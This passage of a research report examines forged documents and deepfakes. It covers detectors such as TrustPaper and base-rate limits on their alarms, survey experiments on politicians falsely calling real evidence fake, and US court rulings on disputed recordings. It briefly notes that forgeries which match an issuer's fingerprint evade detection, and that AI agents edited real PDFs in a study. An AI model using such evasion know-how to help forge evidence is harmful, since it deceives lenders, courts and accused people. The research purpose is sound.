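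Arithmetic also can't expose a forgery that leaves the amounts alone, as the agents did in the underwriter study.

### Comparing a file with its issuer's other files

*TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* (El Jakani, Rhazi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for forgeries of the sick-leave certificates that French online medical services send out as PDFs. The software first builds a fingerprint of each service from its genuine certificates, recording their fonts, the program that produced them, the usual number of revisions and the link in their QR code. It then compares each new certificate with the fingerprint of the service named on it.

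Each type of check gives a score *s* from 0 to 100 and has a weight *w*. The overall score is the larger of two numbers:

S = max(Σ*ws* ÷ Σ*w*, 0.9 × the highest *s*)

The first number is a weighted average. Because of the second, one serious anomaly can decide the result. Suppose the metadata names an editing program that the issuer never uses, which scores 85, and the file has an unfamiliar font, which scores 65. The other checks find nothing, so the weighted average is only about 38. But the second number is 0.9 × 85, or 76.5, and the software classes anything above 69 as falsified. It classes scores from 50 to 69 as suspicious and leaves those files for a person to examine.

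El Jakani and colleagues tested TrustPaper on certificates from two invented issuers, using six ways of changing the date or tampering with the QR code. It flagged all 300 of the simpler forgeries and none of the 60 genuine certificates. Without the fingerprints, the same checks scored every file 49.5, genuine or forged. Ordinary software does many things that look like tampering. For example, one of the invented issuers normally adds a second revision when it signs a certificate.

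The fingerprint's results are impressive, but the test was smaller than it looks. Because the rules are fixed, all certificates from the same issuer that were forged with the same technique received the same score. The 300 successes therefore amount to ten different cases, one for each combination of five techniques and two issuers. The 60 genuine certificates amount to two cases, which is far too few to estimate a false positive rate for real documents.

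The software also missed all 60 forgeries made by someone who knew the fingerprint and matched it. Each scored zero, the same as a genuine certificate. El Jakani and colleagues had expected this, and say their method can only make such forgeries harder to produce. An agent that edits a genuine statement already has much of the fingerprint in place, so the added difficulty may be small.

Someone also has to collect the genuine files. A large lender could collect them for the banks that issue most of its applicants' statements, but it would struggle to do so for thousands of small employers. If a bank updated its software, its new statements would cause false alarms until the lender updated the fingerprint. Fingerprints would not reveal a false statement that a corrupt employee produced on the bank's own system.

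### Why editing a real file is a different threat

In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) reaches the more reassuring conclusion that the image generators tested pose a limited threat where checks examine materials and texture. Vinogradov used a range of generators to create identity documents, replace portraits, add text and place a document in a realistic scene. Many results looked plausible at first glance, but up close the generators had distorted tiny lettering and smoothed out security patterns. Portraits meant to look laser-engraved looked like grey digital photographs.

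This was one expert's judgement of selected examples, without scores or a comparison group, and newer generators may do better. Vinogradov also warns that the clues disappear in blurred or heavily compressed photographs. A company that accepts poor pictures of passports therefore loses much of the protection built into them.

His conclusion is consistent with the failures of detectors on receipts and bank statements, because a passport is much harder to imitate. Passport makers use inks, holograms and engraving that a flat digital image cannot reproduce. A genuine bank statement downloaded as a PDF is an ordinary digital file, so it has no special paper or ink for a forger to get wrong.

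Someone who edits a real file has even less to imitate, because almost everything on the page is genuine. In the underwriter study, the transactions described a real person's spending, so a reviewer looking for an implausible financial history would not have found one. Some detectors of AI-generated images face a similar difficulty because they assume that a generator produced the whole image. Wu and colleagues excluded two such detectors from their test because the genuine pixels would have overwhelmed the forged ones.

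Vinogradov found indirect evidence that professional forgers also prefer to start from real documents. Judging from public samples, two underground sellers of fake identity documents appeared to rely on templates of real ones, with AI playing a minor part at most. This suggests that a test using documents invented from scratch may miss the method forgers find most useful.

Edited electronic documents were the hardest category in *Beyond Natural Images*. PROBE was right about only 39% of those edited with one generator and 36% of those edited with another, which is worse than guessing. Scores that low mean that it detected a real difference but classified it the wrong way, probably because it was trained mostly on photographs. Even the new detector, which was trained on documents, scored only 66% and 50%. These forgeries were images of electronic documents, whereas the agents in the underwriter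 study changed the text inside the PDF itself, which leaves no generated pixels to find.

Software can detect forgeries better when it focuses on the fields a forger is most likely to change. *Field-Localized Forgery Detection for Digital Identity Documents* (2026) compared a detector that examined whole identity documents with one that first located the portrait and text fields. The first was no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.47 to 0.53, while the second reached 0.83 to 0.93. When tuned so that its two error rates were equal, the second detector still missed about 20% to 25% of forgeries and wrongly flagged the same share of genuine documents.

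### Who carried out the tests

Simiao Ren of Scam.ai is an author of five of the studies: the underwriter study, *GPT4o-Receipt*, *AIForge-Doc*, *DOCFORGE-BENCH* and *When the Forger Is the Judge*. Ren is also the first author of the experiment that asked models to alter a pay stub. Scam.ai builds detectors for forged documents and lists the datasets from *GPT4o-Receipt* and *AIForge-Doc* among its products for researchers.

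Not all the co-authors work at the company. *AIForge-Doc* lists university addresses for several of its authors. The underwriter paper contradicts itself, describing its authors as employees of the company in one place and some of them as independent researchers in another.

A company that sells detectors benefits when people believe that staff and existing software can't spot forgeries. That doesn't make the results wrong, and the company has released several datasets so that others can repeat the software tests. *Beyond Natural Images*, a paper from Nanjing University of Information Science and Technology, other universities and the Chinese technology company Baidu, also found the same weakness in existing detectors.

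The evidence on people is weaker. All three human studies above come from this one group, and outsiders can't repeat the underwriter study with the same files because they are private. An independent lender could run a better study by mixing forged statements with genuine ones and giving them to staff during a normal working day.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a detector much better than those in most of these tests would produce mostly false alarms if forgeries were rare. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 files, of which 1% are forged, and its detector catches 95% of forged files but wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. It would flag 95 of the 100 forged files and 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so only about 16% of its 590 alarms would be correct.

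Catching every forgery would raise the share of flagged files that are forged to only 17%. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.5% would raise it to about two-thirds. A lender that wants reliable alarms should therefore care more about how often a detector flags genuine files than about the last few forgeries it misses.

In the receipt study, when Claude flagged a receipt as fake, it was right about 98% of the time, but three-quarters of the receipts were fake. That figure would be lower if fakes were rarer. The last column of the table repeats the same calculation assuming that only 1% of receipts are fake and the error rates stay the same.

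| Checker | Fakes caught | Real receipts flagged | Alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% | 12% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% | 9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% | 6% |
| Human raters | 77.0% | 12.0% | 6% |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% | 1% |

Gemini ranks above Claude because it flagged fewer real receipts as fake, although it missed far more fakes. Grok caught all but one of the fakes by labelling almost every receipt fake.

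An alarm that is right 16% of the time can still be useful if the lender responds by calling the document's issuer. The lender would have to check 590 files instead of 10,000, and would find 95 of the 100 forgeries. But if it treated each alarm as proof of fraud, 495 honest applicants would lose their loans.

A second detector would help only if it made different mistakes from the first. If two detectors with these error rates made mistakes independently, about 78% of the files that both flagged would be forged. Two products that look for the same compression pattern will often be wrong about the same files, so their agreement would add little.

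The share of forgeries also depends on how a file arrives. A statement that a customer uploads for a routine loan is probably genuine, but one that arrives anonymously with an accusation against Dana Whitlock is much more suspect. If 30% of such files were forged, 89% of those the same detector flagged would be forgeries, and a file that passed would still have about a 2% chance of being forged. Both figures assume that the detector catches 95% of forgeries, far more than any of the tests on edited electronic documents supports. If the detector did no better than guessing, Whitlock's employer might still wrongly take a pass as confirmation that she had accepted bribes.

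False alarms can also help the guilty. If the software flagged the genuine statement that shows her colleague taking bribes, he could cite the result to support his claim that the statement was fake.

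## Survey experiments on dismissing real evidence as fake

Whitlock's colleague, who did take bribes, gains from calling his bank statement a fake only if other people believe the claim or at least forgive him because of it. Researchers have tested how people react to such claims, mostly using accusations against politicians. In the largest tests, Schiff and colleagues ran five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022.

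### Real scandals and invented replies

Each respondent saw a real scandal involving one of four former politicians: the Democrats Jesse Jackson and John Murtha, and the Republicans Tim James and Todd Akin. All four had made insensitive or embarrassing remarks, mostly about race, ethnicity, gender or identity. In two of the experiments, some respondents watched a clip of about ten seconds and others read a transcript of it. The other three experiments used only text.

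Most respondents then read a reply from the politician that the researchers had invented. In one version, the politician called the story false and misleading and stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days. In another, the politician blamed opponents for spreading it. A comparison group saw no reply, as if the politician had decided to stay silent. Everyone answered four questions about whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the answers into one score.

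The table shows how much each claim raised that score compared with silence, in the two experiments that used both text and video. The increases are in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out people's scores are.

| Date | Evidence | Claim stressing uncertainty | Claim blaming opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Text | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| November 2022 | Text | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| February 2021 | Video | No clear effect | No clear effect |
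| November 2022 | Video | No clear effect | 0.14 |

Across the four experiments that included a silent politician, the first kind of claim raised support by 0.17 and the second by 0.21 when the scandal was reported in text. Political psychologists regard 0.2 as a medium effect. In February 2021, 44% of those who read the story without a reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read either claim.

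Respondents could not have known that the claims were false. An innocent politician who made the same statement about an invented story would presumably gain about as much, so the result is partly good news for people like Whitlock.

The remaining experiment compared the uncertainty claim with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. The claim beat the apology by 0.10 standard deviations. The plain denial did no better than the apology, but the claim beat the denial by only 0.06, which could easily be chance. This weakens the case for a new kind of dividend. If "it's fake news" works no better than "I didn't say it", liars may have gained about as much before deepfakes. Schiff and colleagues accept this possibility, but point out that plain denials may also work better now because people know how much false material circulates.

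### Why the claims worked

The two claims correspond to two theories about why a false denial helps. In the first, informational uncertainty, people who want to get the facts right hear that anything could be fake, become less sure that the scandal happened, and so punish the politician less. The denial should then work best on independents, who have no party loyalty to base their judgment on. In the second, oppositional rallying, supporters want a reason to stay loyal, and an attack on the other side gives them one. The denial should then work best on members of the politician's own party.

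The data fit neither theory very well. Blaming opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among people from the politician's own party, but also by 0.17 among people from the other party, who might have been expected to dislike it. Independents responded no more strongly to the uncertainty claim than the politician's own party did. The two claims seem to have raised support among much the same groups.

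The evidence on belief is also mixed. In three experiments, respondents said whether they believed the story, and neither claim changed their answers significantly. Schiff and colleagues suspected that the question was ambiguous, since "the story" could mean the scandal or the politician's account of it. In the last experiment, they asked whether the politician "really said" the words. Of those who saw no reply, 44% agreed, compared with 36% after the uncertainty claim and 35% after the claim that blamed opponents. The clearer question is probably the better measure, but only one experiment used it.

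Careless answers don't explain the gains in support. In the four experiments that recruited people through the survey company Lucid, only 37% to 44% of respondents passed both attention checks, but the effects were at least as strong among those who did.

The difference between belief and support matters outside politics. A voter can overlook an offensive remark without doubting that the politician made it, but Whitlock's employer has to decide whether a buyer took money. For the employer, the drop in belief of eight or nine percentage points is more relevant than the gain in support. Even without a denial, fewer than half of the respondents said they believed an accurate written report.

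A single false claim by a politician did not lower trust in the media compared with silence. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the uncertainty claim than after an apology, but this may be because an apology confirms that the reporting was right.

### What a fact-check can undo

In the second experiment, some respondents read the uncertainty claim followed by a statement, attributed to a non-partisan fact-checking organisation, that there was evidence the politician had made the comments as originally reported. According to *Supporting Material for The Liar's Dividend*, the claim alone raised support by 0.077 standard deviations compared with silence, while the claim followed by the fact-check left support 0.012 standard deviations lower than silence did.

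The fact-check removed the whole gain, but the gain was small. At 0.077, it was less than half the combined estimate and only borderline significant. Conditions were also unusually favourable to the fact-check, because the correction came immediately and the politician had no chance to answer it. Few people look for corrections on their own. At the end of the survey, fewer than 2% of respondents clicked on advice about spotting false stories.

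Experiments on fake scandals have produced conflicting results on whether fact-checks help a damaged reputation. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) tested 2,085 people and found that fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal damaged politicians' reputations, and that journalists' fact-checks reduced the damage. In research described in PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, fact-checks made people less likely to believe the footage but did not repair the reputations. If the second result is right, a victim can prove that a video is fake and still be worse off. Text-only fakes did no substantial harm in Dan's experiment. That is more encouraging for Whitlock, although people may take a forged bank statement more seriously than a written story about a politician.

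### Whether video still resists denial

Politicians gained little by calling a real video fake. The same resistance to denials would hurt an innocent person who appears in a convincing deepfake, because viewers might not believe a true denial either. Schiff and colleagues suggest that there may be no "truth-teller's dividend".

Their result for video was also less clear-cut than it first appears. Politicians in the text groups only had to call a story false, while those in the video groups claimed the clip was a deepfake, which implies that somebody went to the trouble of making one. That was harder to believe in February 2021 than it is now. By November 2022, blaming opponents did work against video, with an effect statistically indistinguishable from the one against text. The share of respondents who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%. Growing awareness is only one possible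 explanation, though, because the later experiment also took place just after an election, when partisan feeling was high, and used a different and more attentive panel.

A German experiment from early 2024 found a much larger effect. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people, most of them students, genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words during a speech. The participants read an allegation that the politician had been drunk, followed by an invented reply. Half read an apology and half read a claim that the video was a deepfake. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who read the deepfake claim rated one politician's leadership ability at 4.39 on average and the other's at 4.07, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 among those who read the apology. People who read the deepfake claim were also more inclined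 to think the video had been manipulated.

These gaps are large, but they don't contradict the earlier result, because no group saw a politician who stayed silent. Apologising for being drunk at work amounts to a confession, so the apology may have lowered the ratings more than the deepfake claim raised them. The apology also confirms that the video is real, which would make people less suspicious of it. Greater suspicion of the video accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings.

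Grohmann and colleagues rightly note, though, that half of the American clips were somewhat familiar to respondents, and it is hard to persuade people that something they remember from the news never happened. The German participants generally didn't know the politicians or the incidents. Most recordings in private disputes are also new to the people who have to judge them.

Someone other than the accused can also call a real video fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made a video in which John Carter, a fictional local official, seems to have been secretly filmed in a bar admitting he took a bribe. One version was unedited footage of an actor. Without a warning, 35 of 39 people concluded from it that Carter was guilty. Of the 38 people falsely warned that the video had been identified as a deepfake,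 25 still did.

In another of their experiments, from September 2024, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to having been seen eating meat. Her confession was believed by 45 of the 57 people who saw a false notice, compared with 50 of the 60 who didn't. The average rating of her guilt was also lower with the notice, but the difference could be due to chance. In both cases, most people trusted a genuine video over a notice that seemed to come from the platform showing it. A denial from the accused would probably persuade even fewer people, since the accused has an obvious reason to lie.

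Video therefore probably still withstands denial better than text does, but these results are too old to show what happens now. University of Colorado Boulder (2025) reported that new generators had made it remarkably easy to create lifelike clips, including fraudulent witness testimony. If people adjust as the belief calculation suggests, "that's AI" should become a more effective excuse as such clips become more common. Repeating the 2021 experiment with unfamiliar videos and a politician who stays silent would be a fairly cheap way to test this.

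### Warnings that weaken genuine evidence

A general warning about deepfakes may also lead people to doubt a real recording, even when nobody has said anything about that recording. In the Carter experiment, with 275 Americans in April 2023, some participants first saw this warning: "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". On a scale from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty), the average rating after the genuine confession was 2.18 without the warning and 1.49 with it.

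With only 39 people in each group, the true effect could be anything from slight to very large. Most people who saw the warning still reached the right answer. From the video, 32 of the 39 concluded that Carter was guilty, compared with 35 of the 39 who saw no warning. Those who were warned were less sure, but no more likely to think the video was a deepfake. The warning seems to have made them more cautious about relying on any video, which is bad for an honest accuser whose only evidence is a recording.

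The general warning had a bigger effect on the deepfake version of the confession, lowering the average guilt rating from 2.14 to 0.73, but the experiment was too small to establish that the two effects differed. Many people would accept some loss of belief in genuine recordings if warnings reliably reduced belief in fakes by twice as much.

Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings. That is a strong conclusion to draw from groups of 39, but other research is consistent with it. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) cite several earlier studies in which general warnings did little or nothing to help people detect deepfakes and often lowered trust in all content.

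Warnings about a particular video are more useful, but they don't fully protect the person accused in it. Spearing and colleagues gave 1,250 people in Britain an account of a fictional hit-and-run. Most of them then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. A notice that the video had been flagged as a deepfake made viewers less inclined to think the politician was guilty, but they were still more inclined to think so than people who had read only the account. Viewers found the witness more credible with an Indian accent than with a British one, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The experiment had no genuine witness video, so it doesn't show how a mistaken flag would affect an honest witness.

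Even people who accept that a video is fake may rely on it. In Clark and Lewandowsky's first experiment, 52 people saw the deepfake of Carter with a specific warning and agreed that it was fake, but 28 of them still cited what he said in it as a reason to think him guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that some may have been playing along with a made-up story in which the video was the only evidence. A real employer would have other evidence to consider.

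Labels that merely identify content as AI-generated can have a similarly partial effect. In one study they cite, such labels reduced belief in the content but hardly changed whether people said they would engage with it. This limits their use against reputational attacks, since people can pass on an accusation they don't believe.

Training people to spot fakes can also make them more suspicious without making them more accurate. *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence*, by Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht, describes an experiment at Swansea University in which participants learned how well they had distinguished deepfakes from real videos. Their accuracy did not improve, but they became more likely than a comparison group to suspect that later videos were fake. Staff training on forged documents should therefore include tests on genuine ones too.

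### How mock jurors treated a genuine video

Unlike survey respondents, jurors hear both sides, listen to experts and have to reach a decision together. In September 2023 the TRUE project, which studies trust in recordings made by ordinary people, staged a fictional criminal trial around a real video of an airstrike in Yemen. A former judge of the International Criminal Court presided and experienced barristers took part, according to Swansea University's *TRUE project holds landmark mock trial to test jurors' trust*. The researchers filmed the trial, showed it to mock jurors and transcribed their deliberations.

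The jurors generally accepted the video as authentic because they trusted the expert who testified about it. They spent most of their time discussing whether the evidence was strong enough to convict, and deepfakes were not central. Jenkins and colleagues report that the jurors worried more that the person who had filmed the airstrike was not available to testify. *Judge and Jury Perceptions of Open Source Evidence*, which combines a fictional jury trial with interviews with international judges, found that people deciding cases wanted corroboration and considered whether the source might be biased. Both results are consistent with Cheng's view that trust will come to depend on the source.

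They don't show what happens when a lawyer insists that a genuine recording is AI-made. To measure that, researchers would need to show some juries a trial in which the defence makes the claim and others the same trial without it, then compare the verdicts. A third set could hear the claim followed by an expert's reply, which might make a large difference given how much the TRUE jurors relied on expert testimony.

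The jurors' lack of concern may also be out of date, since they were judging a 2023 trial. And a video of an airstrike is harder to fake convincingly than a few lines of text, so a jury that readily accepts the video might still doubt a screenshot.

### From politicians to private disputes

Schiff and colleagues chose politicians who had left office so that the experiments would not influence anyone's vote. Respondents probably didn't care much about these politicians. If a politician were still in office, supporters might be more eager to accept an excuse, or most people might already have made up their minds.

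Reactions to a deepfake that circulated in Sudan suggest that political loyalty can strongly affect whether people believe a recording. In March 2024 a news presenter posted a recording in which Sudan's military leader, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, supposedly talked to a deputy about an attack on civilians. Investigators later found that AI had generated it. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analysed the comments and found that only 10.3% mentioned AI. Commenters generally distrusted the post, mostly because it conflicted with their political views. Some believed the recording but explained it in a way that suited their side. Those who rejected the fake because of their politics might have rejected a genuine recording just as quickly. Commenters also may not represent the wider public, because people with strong opinions are more likely to comment.

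The survey experiments also provide little evidence about how long a denial helps. Respondents in three of the five studies typically finished in about four minutes, and the politician's reply came straight after the scandal. In real life, days may pass before a denial, and journalists may then find more evidence. In the research described by PsyPost, which followed people for longer, the bad feeling caused by fake videos had largely faded by the end of a week. The benefit of a false denial might fade too, but an employer or a court might already have acted on it. Grohmann and colleagues also raise the possibility that people stop believing someone who keeps calling things deepfakes.

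Private disputes differ from these experiments in ways that could help or hurt a liar. Whitlock's colleague has no political party to rally, but he may have friends at work. His employer has money at stake and, unlike a survey respondent, can call the bank. Claiming that the bank statement is fake gives the employer a reason to call, so the excuse may fail faster than it would for a politician.

A liar can dismiss private messages as fake more easily than records that a bank can confirm. An employee who complains of threats from a manager may have only screenshots as evidence. If the manager falsely claims that AI made them, the company may decide that it can't tell who is right and do nothing.

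## Court decisions on disputed evidence and a survey of judges

A judge who can't tell whether an item of evidence is genuine still has to admit or exclude it. Under the US federal rules of evidence, and state rules modelled on them, the party offering the item only has to present enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find it genuine. The jury then decides whether it is. Admitting a recording therefore doesn't mean the judge has found it genuine.

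### Forged exhibits in a California housing case

Ariel and Maridol Mendones sued the property company Cushman & Wakefield in a California housing dispute. They had no lawyer, according to Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*. In March 2025 they asked Judge Victoria Kolakowski to decide the case in their favour without a trial, and supported the request with exhibits including video testimony from a woman named Geri Haas.

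eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) describes what made Kolakowski suspicious. She compared two of the videos with a third that seemed to show the real Haas. The woman in the first two looked only roughly like her and had a different accent. She spoke in a monotone, her mouth did not match the words, and the footage looped. Another exhibit was a picture from a doorbell camera into which someone had inserted a man. He was in colour, but the background was in black and white.

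Two other exhibits were screenshots of messages. Kolakowski had ordered the plaintiffs to answer questions about their evidence under oath, and they declared that one screenshot came from Instagram and the other from a Zoom group chat on an iPhone. Their answers gave her something to check the screenshots against. Both had the same menu bar at the bottom, as Michael Berman recounts in a commentary on the case, and the lettering in the second looked wrong. Kolakowski concluded that AI had generated the screenshots or that someone had at least materially altered them.

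The metadata of one Haas video also contradicted the plaintiffs. Maridol Mendones declared that the Haas videos involved AI, but blamed Haas for supplying them. According to the metadata, an iPhone 6 Plus had recorded the video with software that long predated Apple's AI features. Those features also need a much newer phone. Kolakowski found Mendones's explanation unbelievable. Her reasoning has a gap, since Haas or anyone else could have used another company's AI tool on another machine. She also suspected that someone had added to the metadata later, because it included a copyright claim, which is rare in such data.

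In September 2025 Kolakowski dismissed the case permanently. She had considered only excluding the fake exhibits but called that "effectively toothless", because other fakes might get past the court and the defendants. She decided against referring the plaintiffs for prosecution. The plaintiffs had contested her provisional ruling but did not attend the final hearing, and in early November she refused to reconsider, according to TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony*.

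Kolakowski had named nine suspect exhibits and found five of them fake or altered. She remained suspicious of the other four but wrote that the court did not have the time, funding or technical expertise to test them. The five were enough to end the lawsuit, but if the plaintiffs had submitted only the other four, she might have had no grounds to act. Daniel Capra, the reporter of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, thinks the threat of dismissal may deter some forgers, but he also calls the deepfake in this case one of the worst ever.

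Forged messages reached American courts before language models were a plausible source of them. Berman compares the iPhone evidence with *Rossbach v. Montefiore*, a 2021 case in which the plaintiff relied on a harassing text message displayed on her iPhone 5. A forensic expert showed that the phone's operating system could not have displayed an emoji in the message. In both cases, the forgery conflicted with a fact about a device that the forger had apparently not checked. An AI agent could look up such facts, so this kind of mistake may become rarer.

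A forgery can also do serious harm without a court ruling on its authenticity. In papers before the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, researchers describe *United States v. Hernandez*, in which an informant gave the US government false audiovisual evidence and a grand jury indicted an innocent person as a result. Prosecutors later had the case against that person dismissed without giving a reason. The court file contains no decision about the recording, and a search of it for the word "deepfake" would have found nothing. The explanation came out in open court only in January 2026, when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. The researchers do not say whether the informant used AI.

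### Recordings that litigants called fake

In *State v. Amyda*, an Iowa woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothes, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the man's hand, and identified him as Max Amyda. Police never found the device that recorded the video. Amyda's lawyer argued that nobody who saw the events or made the recording had testified, and that AI could have produced the video. The trial judge admitted the video, and a jury convicted Amyda.

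The Iowa Supreme Court unanimously upheld the conviction on 9 October 2026 in an opinion by Justice Mansfield, according to On Brief, a blog about Iowa appeals. Brown (2026) explains in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* that the justices decided the woman's detailed recognition was enough for a jury to find the video genuine. Amyda had pointed to well-known deepfakes but to nothing to suggest that this video had been manipulated.

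That result is sensible on these facts. If news stories about deepfakes were enough to exclude a recording, nobody could use one. But earlier in the year, the Iowa Court of Appeals had also treated the possibility of a deepfake as a question for the jury. Amyda had told the jury that the video was fake, without offering support. He lost, although another jury might have been more receptive.

Judges can limit unsupported arguments that evidence is fake. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019), in which a federal appeals court agreed that a trial judge could bar a demonstration of how easily people can fake a text message, because nothing connected it to the messages in that case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal judge overturned a judgment for the defendant after defence counsel told jurors, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos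 were manufactured. These rulings let judges restrain the liar's dividend in court, where the accused has to argue from evidence, but employers and newspaper readers have no equivalent protection.

An unsupported claim can still take a lot of work to answer. In *DeMissie v. Ford*, a 2026 case in the federal court in Nevada, the plaintiff had sued after a scuffle with casino security. He alleged that the police and the casino had inserted speech he never uttered into their footage, and pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the casino's video that he thought could not occur naturally. A police systems administrator swore that the department could not add audio or video to its recordings, and a forensic analyst for the casino's owner examined its files and vouched for them. The judge watched the footage, saw no alteration, and ruled that the plaintiff's personal belief was not enough.

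The police and the casino had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the plaintiff offered nothing to rebut their experts. A casino can afford to answer a claim like this, but an employee whose manager falsely calls her screenshots fake may not be able to, even if the manager has as little evidence as this plaintiff did.

In *Burnley v. Valentin*, also from 2026, the defendant in a dispute over a settlement said that the voice in a recorded phone call was a deepfake. The federal judge in Virginia held a hearing and accepted the recording because a person who knew the defendant's voice identified it. Courts have long allowed this method, and the recording may well have been genuine. But Capra objects that someone who knows a voice can still mistake a good imitation for it. The forger in the Pikesville case had cloned the principal's voice from a private conversation, so his recording was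 designed to pass this kind of test. *Burnley* shows how little evidence a party may need to have a recording accepted, and it leaves some doubt about whether the defendant was lying.

Some courts have ruled without deciding whether the disputed evidence was fabricated. The defendant in *United States v. Martinez* (2026) wanted to inspect government wiretap equipment to show that recordings were fabricated. The judge refused, expecting the government to be able to authenticate them, but left the defendant free to tell the jury that they were fake. In *Bryan v. City of Philadelphia*, a man claimed that prosecutors had convicted him with police body-camera footage altered by AI. The judge rejected the lawsuit because some claims were too late and others belonged in a different type of proceeding.

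Together these cases put an innocent person in a difficult position. If Dana Whitlock says only that someone forged the bank statement, she sounds like a guilty person who is lying. The bank can help her by confirming that the account does not exist. To challenge the email thread, she may need her employer's mail records, an examiner to search them and a lawyer to present the result. Requiring some evidence from the person who disputes a document keeps out unsupported lies, but also true denials from people who can't pay for proof.

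### Why New York's highest court excluded three videos

In February 2026 New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, took a stricter view of video evidence in *Matter of M.S.* Erie County had accused a mother of failing to protect her 14-year-old daughter from sexual abuse by the mother's boyfriend. The only evidence of the abuse was three videos from the summer of 2019, which came from a Syracuse man whom the FBI was investigating over child abuse images. He told an agent he had hacked the family's security camera and saved parts of the footage.

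The mother identified her daughter and her boyfriend in still images, and a state police investigator testified that the living room matched the one in the videos. The FBI agent said he had noticed no sign of tampering. The daughter denied in a recorded interview that anyone had touched her, but the family court judge watched the recording and thought she seemed too frightened to speak honestly. The daughter, the mother, the boyfriend and the hacker did not testify in court. The judge admitted the videos and found that the mother had abused both her children, and an appeals court agreed.

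The Court of Appeals reversed that decision by four votes to three. *In the Matter of M.S*, written by Chief Judge Wilson (2026), relied on *People v. Patterson*, a 1999 case about a grocery store robbery. *Patterson* allows a proponent to authenticate a video through testimony from someone who saw the events or ran the camera, or through other testimony that the video accurately shows what was in front of the camera. The court in *Patterson* found the foundation inadequate even though the shopkeeper had given police the tape within two weeks and an officer had confirmed that it showed the layout of the shop.

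Wilson thought the evidence in *M.S.* was weaker. The videos were extracts from a longer recording that nobody had recovered, and about two and a half years had passed before the FBI found them. The man who chose the extracts was facing prosecution. The county had not established that the FBI agent was an expert in authenticating video, and had not asked him whether he had examined the files for tampering.

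Wilson also explained why matching the room was not enough. Forgers often start with real footage of people and places and change only the part they care about. The sofa and the lamp would then match whether or not the abuse happened. By the earlier belief calculation, a detail that is equally likely in a genuine and a forged video should not change anyone's mind.

That argument is strong for furniture but weaker for other details. Judge Singas pointed out in dissent that the boyfriend's locked bedroom had no camera, yet police found objects there that were seen in the footage of the abuse. In one video, he asked the daughter about a "shot", and the date stamp was shortly after she had received two vaccinations. A forger who had watched the living room for a long time might have learned some of this, but would have needed much more knowledge and effort than to copy the furniture. Wilson treated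 the matching objects much like the layout of the shop in *Patterson*, which seems to undervalue them.

The boyfriend's computers and cameras, which police had obtained under search warrants, may have held better evidence, but the county offered nothing from them. Lars Daniel, whose article appears in the papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, considers examining the source device the only consistently reliable method when authenticity is seriously disputed. Nobody can now test the videos, because the family court ordered them destroyed in August 2024, while the mother was seeking a further appeal.

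### The dissenters' warning

Judge Troutman objected that nobody had used the word "deepfake" in the family court. The mother's lawyer had said only that the footage might have been "heavily altered". Troutman feared that a party opposing a video could now suggest it was a deepfake and leave the party offering it to prove otherwise. She doubted that child protection agencies could find or afford enough experts to do that. An abuser will not authenticate a video of his own crime, and making a child do it would add to the harm.

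Singas also argued that the technology of the time could not have produced the videos. By 2022, she wrote, software could convincingly change how people looked in footage of real events, but could not convincingly invent whole scenes. Wilson replied that tools for making deepfakes had been widely available since 2017, and that the state of the technology was beside the point because the county had to show that its evidence was reliable. Singas has the better argument about these videos, since swapping faces would not have been enough to create them, but her argument will not help a party offering footage from 2026.

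Singas also worried about other litigants. A defendant with a genuine video that proves an alibi might have to hire an expert or give up the right not to testify. She saw no principled reason why the ruling would not also apply to writings, signatures and photographs. If it did, Whitlock would benefit. An agent can look up the names and contract dates that make the forged emails convincing, so a proponent should not be able to authenticate them just by showing that those details are correct.

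The majority denied that it had gone so far. Wilson wrote that circumstantial evidence could still help to authenticate a video, that child victims did not have to testify, and that the hacker or the FBI agent might have provided an adequate foundation. He also stressed that the court had not found the videos false. But in *A new wrinkle in video authentication in New York*, the retired judge Richard Dollinger (2026) wrote that the court appeared to have created a new rule. Capra also reads the decision as placing the burden on the proponent even when the opponent has offered no evidence of a deepfake.

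The New York and Iowa decisions are hard to reconcile fully, although the woman in *Amyda* testified about her own body and bedroom, while the county in *M.S.* relied on police officers. Other courts have been closer to Iowa's approach. Singas cited *Mooney v. State* (2024), in which Maryland's highest court discussed deepfakes and held that the party offering evidence need not rule out every possibility that it is not authentic.

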